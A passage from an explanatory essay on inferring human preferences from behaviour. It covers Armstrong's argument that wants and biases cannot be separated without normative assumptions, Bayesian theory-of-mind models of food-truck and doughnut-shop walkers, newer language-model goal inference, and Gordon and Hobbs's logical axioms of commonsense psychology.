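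They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores reward takes no longer to run than the behaviour. Limiting the complexity of only the planner, or only the reward, doesn't help either, because in each absurd pair one of the two is trivially simple. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's shorter account of the theorem to readers in machine learning, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and he thinks it only suggests that regularisation would fail too.

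A similar ambiguity arises in physics, where you could explain the planets' orbits by invisible angels that push everything around exactly as general relativity predicts. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* uses this example to explain why physicists can live with such ambiguity. An engineer could use either theory, because both make the same predictions. But two accounts of a person's wants can make the same predictions and still call for very different help. One commenter imagines a man who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. Perhaps he would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it. Or perhaps he wants heroin and is making a mistake by avoiding it, since if he tried it he would behave like someone who wanted it. A helper who believed the first account would wean him off coffee, while one who believed the second would bring him heroin.

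### The chocolate auction

Charlie Steiner describes a tension between modelling people as having clear values and modelling their psychology realistically. A model that assumes a driver is perfectly rational implies clear but absurd wants, such as a preference for going without a seatbelt. A more realistic model allows for laziness and bias, but the more of his behaviour it can treat as error, the less that behaviour reveals about what he wants.

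An example from Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, shows how this happens. A man bids for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which gives him a reason to bid what the chocolate is worth to him. Suppose he bids £5 for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer calls "sweet", and £3 for dark chocolate, which the auctioneer calls "sour". He also bids £1 more if the auctioneer has just mentioned a high number and £1 less after a low one. Most people would say that he prefers milk chocolate and suffers from *anchoring*, a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. But there are at least six readings of his bids:

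| Errors he makes | What he wants |
|---|---|
| None | Milk chocolate, and to name prices close to numbers he has just heard |
| None | Dark chocolate, to hear his chocolate called "sweet", and to name prices close to numbers he has just heard |
| Numbers sway him | Milk chocolate |
| Numbers sway him | Dark chocolate, and to hear his chocolate called "sweet" |
| Words sway him | Dark chocolate, and to name prices close to numbers he has just heard |
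| Numbers and words both sway him | Dark chocolate |

When he prefers dark chocolate, it is worth £5 to him and milk chocolate £3, but the word "sweet" adds £2 to his bid and "sour" takes £2 off. Two readings fit if our model allows no errors, four if it allows for anchoring, and six if it also allows for words biasing his bids. Suppose we want to give him one of the two chocolates, labelled as in the auction, with the milk "sweet" and the dark "sour". In the first four readings, the milk chocolate is the better present, because he would get £5 worth of pleasure from it and only £3 from the dark. In the last two, he would be happier with the dark chocolate. The model that allows for the effect of words is more realistic, but it leaves us unsure which chocolate to buy.

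We could try to settle the matter by letting him choose which number the auctioneer mentions. If he enjoys naming prices close to that number, he should choose a low one so that he can enjoy making a cheap bid. If numbers mislead him without his knowing it, he might pick one at random. But even if he does pick at random, we can still call him perfectly rational by supposing he also likes picking numbers at random when asked. Armstrong thinks this seems contrived only because we already assume a great deal about people, including that they want money and are fairly efficient at getting it.

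Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more generally that a person's wants and biases together contain more information than everything the person would ever do, so they can't be deduced from behaviour alone. In the auction, choosing one of six readings takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, which the bids don't supply. One commenter objected that behaviour also contains a great deal of information, and that a model of someone as an agent leaves most of it out. Armstrong answered that we can explain all human behaviour by assuming people are always fully rational, and that this is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

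That answer relies on the unproved conjecture. The missing bits have to come from somewhere, but a preference for simplicity might supply them. The shortest description that can reproduce a thousand photographs of a house would probably include the layout of the rooms, because this helps with many photographs at once, but not the pipes inside the walls. If wants are like the rooms, a simple enough model of behaviour will contain them, but somebody will still have to add the line between wants and mistakes if that line is like the pipes. The auction suggests that at least part of the line has to be added, because calling the pull of a number a mistake doesn't change any of the bids.

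### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

The extra information has to come from what Armstrong calls *normative assumptions*, which distinguish between pairs of planner and reward that produce the same behaviour. Observing behaviour can't show whether such an assumption is true, so Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of what a person wants. He and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's principle that you can't deduce what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

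People make these assumptions without noticing. *Three anchorings* compares three experiments with chocolates. In the first, people look at the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that much for some chocolates, and then say what they would actually pay. Those with higher digits offer more. In the second, one seller is polite and the other very rude, and people presumably offer the rude one less. In the third, one batch is delicious and the other disgusting. In each case, one detail changes and the price changes with it. Almost everybody calls the effect of the digits a bias and the effect of taste a preference, and Armstrong expects people to disagree about the rude seller. (Only the experiment with the digits describes a real finding. The other two are predictions, though fairly safe ones.)

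Armstrong argues that our idea of rationality is mostly a theory of what shouldn't matter. We accept that the time of day can affect a person's preferences but not that a random number should, so nobody thinks a man is irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. Armstrong considers it perfectly rational for a customer to offer less if the seller insults them and the exchange is televised, because the customer's pride and reputation are at stake. He suggests that people explain themselves in terms of a few rich emotions and dismiss small isolated preferences as quirks.

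One commenter extended this to the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves somebody with inconsistent preferences back where he started but poorer. Economists use money pumps as clear proof of irrationality, but that proof depends on assuming that people don't enjoy trading in circles. A man who does enjoy it is buying entertainment, as other people do when they pay repeatedly to go to the cinema.

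Another normative assumption is that regret is accurate. If Charlie finishes a bag of Doritos and says he shouldn't have eaten them, we conclude that eating them was a mistake. Regret about a decision is better evidence about his rationality than regret about how it turned out, because a good decision can turn out badly. But the assumption needs exceptions, since people say they are delighted with presents they don't like, and some people regret everything. Designers could train a machine to recognise insincere statements, but somebody would have to label the examples, which Armstrong points out only means asking people again.

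### Looking inside the head

Looking at how a person reaches a decision might let us avoid these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. These two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

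If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This is some evidence that it's possible to discover what someone wants. But as Armstrong and Mindermann admit, this check works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" really represent those things, and a brain has no such labels.

We can know exactly how an agent works and still not know what it wants. Armstrong describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another button until someone flips the switch back. You could read flipping the switch as brain surgery that forces the machine to act against its wishes, as a release from a tiresome duty, or as a change in which button it enjoys pressing. We could reasonably say that a machine this simple has no wants. But people are also vulnerable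 to drugs, propaganda and brain surgery, and a helper needs to know whether these change what someone wants or only what they do.

### Why people agree about one another

People often agree about what someone wants, which seems strange if behaviour doesn't determine wants. *Humans interpreting humans* gives some deliberately obvious examples. If a man turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, he is probably angry with you. If he is drunk, he is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans. If he tells you an intimate secret, he probably trusts you. Most people, usually including the man himself, would agree with all of these judgements without needing a scan of his brain.

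Armstrong's explanation is that "natural selection is lazy". People judge one another with the same mental machinery, and they use much of it to judge themselves. He therefore makes a more general normative assumption, that one human's view of another's wants and rationality is informative about that person's actual wants and rationality. This assumption applies only between humans. Someone could build an agent for which the random number is the preference and the taste of the chocolate is the bias, though Armstrong agrees that this looks ridiculous if we think of the agent as human.

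This account is plausible, but Armstrong supports it with familiar examples rather than measurements of how often people agree. He accepts that judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person. Shared machinery also makes agreement weaker evidence of accuracy, since people with the same blind spot would agree on a wrong answer. One commenter thought that what people take to be their goals might only be signals to others. An outside observer couldn't tell whether the red-faced man was having a brief tantrum, acting in a play or about to commit murder.

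Designers use the same machinery when they build a model, often without saying so. Armstrong says they choose the scenarios and adjust the formal model until the agent in it seems human. They might, for instance, assume that people are nearly rational when choosing among a few options but not among many. The car's designers would do the same if counting ten ways of overtaking separately made the driver seem to prefer staying behind the lorry. Any sensible designer would merge the ten options into one. Her reason would be her existing belief that a man who overtakes 9 lorries in 10 wants to get past them, not anything in the data.

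Armstrong has no objection to this, as long as designers admit that they are projecting their own judgements onto the agent. They have no correct labels to check each setting against, as they would when tuning an image classifier.

### The preference stance

This way of treating people resembles Dennett's intentional stance, which is meant for predicting behaviour. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) proposes a *preference stance*, which treats something as having preferences that it may be bad at satisfying. Its purpose is to find out what those preferences are so that somebody can satisfy them. In practice the two stances overlap, because Dennett also makes allowances for people's mistakes.

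For Dennett, it is an objective fact whether the intentional stance predicts somebody well. But the rational and anti-rational readings of the driver predict him equally well, so we can't use prediction to choose between them. Armstrong concludes that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world.

Yet people do seem to predict one another better when they get each other's wants right. Armstrong's explanation is that our goals, our beliefs about our goals, and our ways of predicting people evolved together, so one "empathy machine" underlies all three. The machine feels simple because we already have it. It also led people to explain thunder as the work of an angry god. Humans find "Thor is angry" easier to think than the equations of electromagnetism, but it would need far more explanation than the equations for something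 that had never met an angry person.

Armstrong goes further, saying that an AI with perfect predictions of human behaviour could conclude that humans are fully rational, and that "it would not be wrong". That is true if being wrong means making a false prediction. But the AI would be wrong about what people want, in the ordinary sense of "want", because by Armstrong's own account the normative assumptions are part of that meaning.

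### Is a competent person simpler?

Armstrong wrote about the preference stance in reply to the commenter Veedrac. Veedrac accepted that simplicity can't distinguish an abstract planner and reward from their opposites, but objected that a driver is a physical person. Armstrong, he or she argued, hadn't shown that someone who competently pursues a good outcome is no simpler than someone who pursues a bad outcome and systematically fails.

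Armstrong answers that both descriptions refer to one physical person, with the same brain making the same movements, so no physical fact distinguishes them. In his view, we find the competent driver simpler because our empathy machine produces that reading first. This seems right, since even if we found a circuit in the driver's brain that becomes active when he gets past the lorry, we would still have to assume that it represents satisfaction and not disappointment. But Veedrac's intuition does show that we need only a small assumption to reject the anti-rational driver, namely that people are usually better at getting what they want than at avoiding it.

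Another commenter gave an example to make this objection. He had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself in the stomach. He made a sandwich. An anti-rational reading implies that he wanted to stab himself, and he thought one such example was enough to rule out that reading and many others. He proposed choosing the planner and reward by a score. A pair would score well if it predicted what people do, if the reward by itself was high for things people do and low for things they avoid, and if both parts were simple.

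Armstrong agreed that the extreme cases are easy to exclude, and that each takes at most one bit of information. But many other wrong readings remain, and he expects many of them to be simpler than the right one. One such reading might be that a driver is rational about everything except lorries. Each new rule excludes some of these readings, but once designers have added enough rules, they have in effect written the reward by hand. Someone else pointed out that even the rule that people do better than chance could go wrong. If human actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, a machine using this rule might conclude that people want that future.

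Neither side has shown how many rules are enough. With the score, we could certainly reject the man who wants to stab himself, but we couldn't tell whether Charlie wants the Doritos, because the score gives a high reward to whatever people often do.

### A short pointer to what people already know

We may not need to write out all these assumptions ourselves. Psychologists, novelists and Wikipedia editors have already written a great deal about what people want and how they go wrong. In his post on the information argument, Armstrong suggests that an AI that understood human concepts might need only a short instruction, such as to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. When a commenter asked whether that would produce the right assumptions, he said no, but he expected it to come much closer than other approaches and thought it could perhaps be refined.

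*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how this could succeed or fail. Designers would label a few examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". If this works, the machine forms roughly the human concepts of preference, belief and bias from these examples. It can then use everything else people have written as information about them, and learn to recognise lies and exaggerations.

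Without some starting assumptions of this kind, all that writing is only more behaviour. A machine that treats people as fully rational can read a psychology paper on anchoring and conclude that its author wanted to type those words, much as we might treat a speech by a dishonest politician. Armstrong also quotes a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To learn what people prefer from this remark, a reader has to ask whether Herodotus said it, what he knew about war, and how much he was exaggerating. Answering those questions already requires some idea of preferences, beliefs and biases.

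The labelled examples may also fail to generalise. Anchoring looks a lot like a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias don't resemble anchoring or each other. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity, for example, draw on disgust. If some biases are more like preferences than like other biases, a machine could sort every labelled example correctly and still get the next one wrong. Armstrong argues that greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't let an image classifier recover from wrong labels. He doesn't say whether the examples are more likely to generalise or to fail.

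In the comments, Sammy Martin suggested using what people approve of as a second source of information. Charlie eats Doritos but approves of eating fruit. His wants are presumably the same in both cases, so any mismatch must come from bias in either his eating or his stated opinion. Armstrong found this useful, and it could reduce the number of labels that designers have to supply. But the mismatch doesn't show which of the two is biased.

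## The doughnut shop and the food trucks: false beliefs and weak will written in by hand

A hungry student leaves his office to look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks all visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck parked there, turns back, and buys Korean food.

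Most people who watch an animation of this judge that he likes Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck would be round the corner, although it never appears. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hand-written model that reaches the same conclusion. The approach, *Bayesian theory of mind*, infers beliefs and desires from behaviour by assuming that people plan roughly rationally. This assumption is normative in Armstrong's sense, and it excludes from the start a student who always does the opposite of what he wants.

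### Running a planner backwards

The designers list the desires and beliefs the student might have and give each combination a probability before he moves. They also write a planner, which works out how someone with those desires and beliefs would probably act. After seeing what he does, they apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each combination's starting probability by the planner's probability of his actions given that combination, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

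In a simplified version, suppose that the student's favourite food is worth 10 to him, his second choice 5 and his last choice 0, and that each step he takes subtracts 1. The Korean truck is 1 step from his office, the corner where he can see the far spot is 3 steps away, and the far spot is 4.

Suppose he likes Mexican food best and Korean second, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the Mexican truck is in the far spot. Stopping at the Korean truck is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If he goes to look, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 10 − 4 = 6, and a 20 per cent chance of having to walk back for Korean food, which gives 5 − 5 = 0. Looking is therefore worth 4.8 on average. With *b* = 1, the formula for noisy rationality gives him a 69 per cent chance of walking past the Korean truck. Once he sees the Lebanese truck, going on to it is worth −1 and going back is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so he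 has a 98 per cent chance of turning back.

The table does the same for three other possibilities, all equally likely beforehand.

| Favourite, then second choice | What he expects in the far spot | Chance he walks past | Chance he turns back | Both | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean | Mexican truck, 80% likely | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.678 | 90% |
| Mexican, Korean | Mexican truck, 20% likely | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.056 | 7% |
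| Korean, Mexican | Mexican truck, 80% likely | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 2% |
| Lebanese, Korean | Lebanese truck, 80% likely | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Under 1% |

When he has only walked past the Korean truck, the first and last rows are each at 47 per cent. Once he turns back, the last row falls almost to zero.

The real model considers many more combinations and also represents what the student can see. In symbols,

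Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

S is the situation, D his desires, P what he sees, and A what he does. B₀ is what he believes before looking, B₁ is what he believes afterwards, and B is the pair. The right-hand side is easiest to read backwards. The designers start with probabilities for his situation, desires and initial beliefs, then work out what would be in his line of sight, what he would believe after seeing it, and how he would act. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presented an earlier version in which the person already knew everything relevant about the world, so that version could not represent a false belief.

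### How well it matches human judgements

Baker and colleagues showed their animations to 16 people at MIT. After each one, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the walker liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed at first that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. In another experiment, 176 people online knew which food the walker preferred and had to work out from his search where three hidden food carts were.

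The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. In the first, the walker always knows where every truck is. In the second, he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third leaves out beliefs and desires and only associates movements with answers, so moving towards a truck counts as a sign of wanting it. The figures are correlations with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

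| Model | What he wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement model matched judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, but it did worst on desires. Baker and colleagues also had to fit it separately for each experiment, using ten weights for the first and 48 for the second.

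The correlation of 0.91 for desires is a little less impressive than it looks. The 73 animations fell into seven types, such as "goes round the building and comes back", and people's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type. The model distinguished the types very well, but once Baker and colleagues allowed for type, its predictions for individual animations had almost no correlation with those ratings. For beliefs, the model did predict some of the variation within types.

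More importantly, these figures only compare the model with what people thought about the student, who was a triangle on a screen. The researchers had generated his paths by combining layouts, starting points and routes, so nobody could check whether he really wanted Mexican food. They also left out five of the 78 animations because the movements didn't make sense for a rational agent. That is reasonable in a study of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but an assistant also has to deal with its owner's senseless behaviour.

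Baker and colleagues think people may well plan efficiently when walking to food, since animals have done it for so long, and that observers may be right to assume they are rational there. But they acknowledge that observers may make the same assumption in settings where people plan badly. If so, a perfect model of human judgement would copy the mistake. An AI that relied on such a model to infer what people want would also need Armstrong's assumption that people's views of one another are informative.

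### A doughnut on the way to the café

The student's only limitation is that buildings block his view. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added weak will to the model.

Suppose that Anna is choosing between lunch at a vegetarian café, worth 20 to her, and a doughnut, worth 15. The café is 4 steps away, and she will pass the doughnut shop after 3. Evans and colleagues assume that people use *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of something by 1 + *k* × delay, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1, the two options look like this as she walks:

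| Steps taken | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 / 4 = 3.75 | 20 / 5 = 4.00 |
| 1 | 15 / 3 = 5.00 | 20 / 4 = 5.00 |
| 2 | 15 / 2 = 7.50 | 20 / 3 ≈ 6.67 |
| 3 | 15 / 1 = 15.00 | 20 / 2 = 10.00 |

Anna sets out for the café but ends up with a doughnut. This reversal depends on the shape of her discount curve. If she discounted by a fixed 10 per cent per step, the ratio between the two values would be the same from any distance. At the shop door she would compare 15 for the doughnut with 20 × 0.9 = 18 for the café, and she would walk on to the café.

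A model without hyperbolic discounting can explain why somebody one step from the café went into a doughnut shop only by assuming that she prefers doughnuts or that she made a mistake. If she does the same every day, a mistake becomes implausible, and an assistant using that model would start buying her doughnuts. Evans and colleagues make the same point about a man who smokes every day, wishes he could quit, and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

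Evans and colleagues call Anna a *Naive* agent because she plans as if she will still want the café when she reaches the shop. A *Sophisticated* agent foresees the temptation. Suppose that Beth is just as impatient and values the café at 25. At the shop door she would still go in, because the doughnut would be worth 15 to her there and the café only 12.5. She knows this, so at home she compares the doughnut, worth 3.75 from there, with reaching the café by a back street that takes 5 steps and avoids the shop. The café by that route is worth 25 / 6 ≈ 4.17, so she takes the back street.

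An observer could explain Beth's route differently. If it passes a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. A helper should tell her so in that case, but help her avoid doughnuts if she gave in to temptation. Evans and colleagues' program gives each explanation a probability.

They tested the program against people's judgements, as Baker and colleagues had done. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her choose the café before, they rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Other people, without this information, wrote their own explanations. The same three kinds of explanation were most likely in their answers and in the model's results, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both.

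In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker have lunch three times, twice at the doughnut shop and once at the café, which she reached by the longer route. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people thought so. A model without weak will would infer that she preferred doughnuts. People's answers show that they don't simply assume that somebody likes best whatever she chooses most often, but they are little evidence that people take weak will into account. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 points on the 54 per cent, but with one answer from each of 50 people I would expect about 14, so an even split is quite possible.

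The discount formula is also a normative assumption. Evans and colleagues treat 20 and 15 as Anna's real values and the division by delay as a flaw in her planning, but she would buy the same lunch if she really did value a doughnut more when it was right in front of her.

### What the designers wrote, and what it costs

Evans and colleagues wrote much more by hand. They drew the map, listed the places to eat, and allowed only moves from one square to the next. They gave each meal an immediate value and a delayed one, so the model could represent food that is tempting now and disappointing later. They chose the discount formula and the two ways of foreseeing its effects. They set a range for every unknown number and treated all values within it as equally likely. The machine only had to find which combinations fitted the walks.

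The model includes nothing else. People considered that the walker might have wanted a change from the café, but the model doesn't include a taste for variety. It also can't represent Anna going into the doughnut shop because it has started to rain or because she has seen a friend inside.

Such things can be added by hand, but the amount of computation grows quickly because the program checks every combination. Suppose there are three places to eat with ten possible values each, five levels of impatience, five of noise, five degrees of confidence that the noodle shop is open, and three types of agent (Naive, Sophisticated, and one who doesn't discount). That makes 10³ × 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 375,000 possible Annas, and the program has to compute a plan for each. With ten places to eat, there are 3.75 trillion. If she may also be wrong about whether each of the ten is open, she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible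 states of the world to consider. Baker and colleagues accept that perfect planning under this kind of uncertainty is intractable in general, though approximate methods can handle some large problems.

### People who don't think far enough ahead

Anna has a weak will, but she is an excellent planner who can find her way to anything on the map. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who, unlike her, plan badly because planning is hard.

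One test world is a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one case, the player picks up a key and immediately uses it on a door that brings him closer to the blue gem. He needed to collect two other keys first, and now he can never reach the gem. A human observer can see that he wanted it. But a model that puts all the noise in the player's actions treats the move as a bad choice by someone who knew the right plan, and therefore as poor evidence that he wanted the blue gem.

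Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add the noise to the planning instead. Their simulated player searches through possible positions until he reaches a limit, which varies at random and averages about 38 positions with their usual settings. He then heads for the most promising position he has found and plans again when he gets there. If the trouble lies beyond his search, he doesn't foresee it and runs into it.

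This also saves work for the observer. The program keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. When the player makes a move, it extends only the plans that have run out, and gives more weight to guesses that match what he did. It never has to work out the perfect route to every gem. In the maze, it took 3.3 seconds to start up. A conventional method of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning took 3,326 seconds and did no better than choosing a gem at random. Three quarters of the way through the paths, the new method identified the right gem 74 per cent of the time.

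It also identified the right goal 87 per cent of the time in a simulated computer attack with 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states. But the conventional method was more accurate in a taxi game with only 125 states, at 92 per cent against 67 per cent. The conventional method also did better in all four test worlds when the researchers let it see the paths in advance, which no real observer could do.

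In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through the maze and judged which gem the player wanted. The new method's results correlated with their judgements at 0.89, against 0.51 for the conventional method, which had access to the paths in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on paths made by five human players. It identified the right goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a game of spelling words with blocks. These figures are better evidence about wants than any correlation with observers, because they compare the program's answers with the players' actual goals. But the program only had to choose among three gems in the maze or five words in the spelling game.

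Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard the fixed list of goals as an important limitation, since people can want infinitely many things. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses this by generating possible goals from what the player has done so far. If a player puts the letter "i" on top of an "n", the program may generate the goal of spelling "pink". Its planners still have limited foresight, and it still compares the possible goals using Bayes' rule.

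Researchers still use the 2020 method in small worlds. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), the observer must work out which wizard holds an amulet. The program checks every combination of goal and belief. Its designers set all its numbers in advance and kept them the same across four experiments, without fitting any to human behaviour. This makes its predictions a stricter test of the theory than those of a fitted model.

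### Beyond the grid

Outside a grid, designers seldom know which places a person has in mind, let alone how she plans. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate step by simulating pedestrians who walk among 24 places of six kinds. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may believe some are closed. The simulation uses ten of the 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible sets of such beliefs.

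Doering and colleagues wrote the structure by hand, with separate parts for desires and beliefs, and trained a neural network to fill it in. If a pedestrian used to visit a place often and has recently stopped, the network can treat this as a sign that she thinks it is closed. Researchers can change a belief and see how the network's predictions change. Marking a place as closed made the network less likely to predict a visit there, though the effects were complicated.

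For comparison, Doering and colleagues used a hand-written Bayesian planner as an approximate upper limit on how well any method could predict the destination. This works because the simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, as the planner assumes. They say that such assumptions rarely hold outside controlled settings. Their own network has a different problem, because they trained it on the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, which no record of real people's movements includes.

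In a home, the possible goals are endless and planning for each is slow. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep the logic of Bayesian theory of mind but train a small language model to propose goals, rewarding it when those goals make the person's actions likely. In their simulated households, another language model replaces the hand-written planner. It also judges whether each goal is plausible, because otherwise the small model could get a high score by claiming that the person wants every object in the house. That claim would explain whatever the person picked up, so it would be no use to a helper.

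Twelve people tried the system on simulated household tasks. They finished 19.7 per cent faster with its help, but only 2.6 per cent faster with help from the same language model without the training. In tests with simulated people, the gain fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent when the helper kept only its best guess about the goal. So a helper benefits from keeping several hypotheses, as Bayes' rule requires, even when a language model replaces most of the parts that designers used to write.

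Other recent systems keep different parts of the hand-written model. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) compares a builder's actions with what a language model predicts under each possible goal. *HINT-Plan* (2026) infers a person's goal and then plans for the person and a household robot together. It assumes that both know where everything is, so it couldn't represent Anna's false belief about the milk. Most of this work is still done in simulation, and *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) notes the same of systems in which several language models track one another's beliefs and goals.

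### Inferring one want from another

All these methods need observed behaviour, but people care about many things they never get a chance to act on. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never run away from one, so nobody could have learned this from watching him. Statistics about other people can help with common matters such as taste in music, but not with new technologies or disasters that have never happened.

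He proposes inferring such wants from other wants. Just as people act in order to get what they want, they often want one thing because it leads to another. His example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. The value of an outcome *o* is then

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*).

Here r(*o*) is how much she values the outcome for its own sake. The impact on each further outcome *x* is how much she believes *o* changes the expected value of *x*. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks her risk is 10 per cent without the vaccine and 4 per cent with it. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If r(*o*) is −2 because she dislikes the needle, being vaccinated is worth −2 + 6 = 4 to her overall.

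The inference also works in the other direction. If Miriam gets vaccinated, a machine can infer that she probably doesn't want flu, and so would like other things that prevent it. De Font-Reaulx argues that standard inverse reinforcement learning misses this, because it may treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself. A utility function can represent that she values both the vaccination and her health, but not that she values the vaccination because it protects her health.

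If Miriam refuses the vaccine, the formula allows several explanations. She may be immune, so the impact is zero and only the needle counts, for a total of −2. She may wrongly believe that the vaccine doesn't work, which gives the same total. Or she may hate needles enough to outweigh the benefit. A helper should offer her better information only if her belief is false. De Font-Reaulx raises a harder version of this problem with the example of a man who smokes because he thinks it does little harm. He leaves open whether an AI should give the man what he wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts.

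He also claims that this structure makes human values much more predictable than AI researchers tend to assume. The claim is convincing for scorpions and catastrophes, which threaten almost anything a person could want, but less so for the things people value for their own sake, because the formula takes r(*o*) as given. If Charlie eats both fruit and Doritos, the machine still has to infer which basic wants explain this before it can infer any others.

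The proposal includes no experiment, and its examples depend on knowledge that the formula doesn't contain. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this because he knows that scorpions sting, that stings hurt, and that people sleep in bedrooms. A machine using his formula would need probabilities for all these facts and for everything else that might affect what a person wants.

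## Common-sense psychology written out as logical axioms

To infer that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in her bedroom, a machine needs the knowledge that stings hurt. To predict what she will do about it, the machine also needs knowledge of how people plan, remember, try and give up. The computer scientists Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs spent fifteen years writing down this second kind of knowledge. *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (Gordon and Hobbs, 2017) contains about 1,400 axioms in first-order logic, a formal language for stating facts about some or all things of a kind.

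The book is about how people *think* they think. Hobbs and Gordon explain in an earlier overview, *Encoding Knowledge of Commonsense Psychology* (2005), that they want logical theories of everyday concepts, not models that predict behaviour. Their theory of memory, for example, divides the mind into a focus of attention and a store, and a person forgets something when it becomes too hard to retrieve from the store. This could be a good account of what people mean by "I forgot" even if a neuroscientist rejected it as an account of the brain.

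### Choosing what to write down

Gordon began by collecting 372 strategies from ten fields, including warfare, politics, personal relationships and the performing arts. For example, a concert pianist told him that he memorised difficult passages by watching his hands instead of attending to how the keys felt, because he sometimes remembered visual patterns better. He then watched his hands again at the concert. If the details about the piano are removed, this is a plan about attention, perception and memory that would also suit somebody operating a complicated machine. Gordon wrote out every strategy in this general form and merged the duplicate concepts, which left 988, including 635 about mental life.

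The strategies covered some subjects thinly. Their only three concepts about memory were memorising something, retrieving it, and the cue that brings it back. People make finer distinctions when they talk, so a team that included linguistics students collected English words and phrases for each subject. Gordon and Hobbs ended up with 528 psychological concepts for their axioms to cover.

The book has 29 theories of psychology, on subjects such as memory, explanation, emotions, scheduling and the causes of failure. It also has 16 background theories, on subjects such as sets, time and causality. Hobbs writes in *Encoding Commonsense Knowledge* that he and his co-author wrote the background theories after drafting the psychology, because its axioms had used many concepts from outside psychology. Defining a deadline, for example, requires some account of time.

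This method gave Gordon and Hobbs a way to notice gaps, which designers lack when they just write down whatever occurs to them. But a list of concepts doesn't include the inferences people draw with them, so Gordon and Hobbs had to work those out themselves.

### From wanting coffee to walking to the fridge

Hobbs and Gordon (2010), in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, build up their main rule about goals in stages. The first version says that if you want something, you also want whatever causes it. This can't be right, because you may not know what causes it, or may be wrong about it. They therefore replace the cause with a *believed* cause. Leaving out some of their notation, the rule becomes

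goal(*a*, *e*₂) ∧ believe(*a*, cause(*e*₁, *e*₂)) ∧ etc → goal(*a*, *e*₁).

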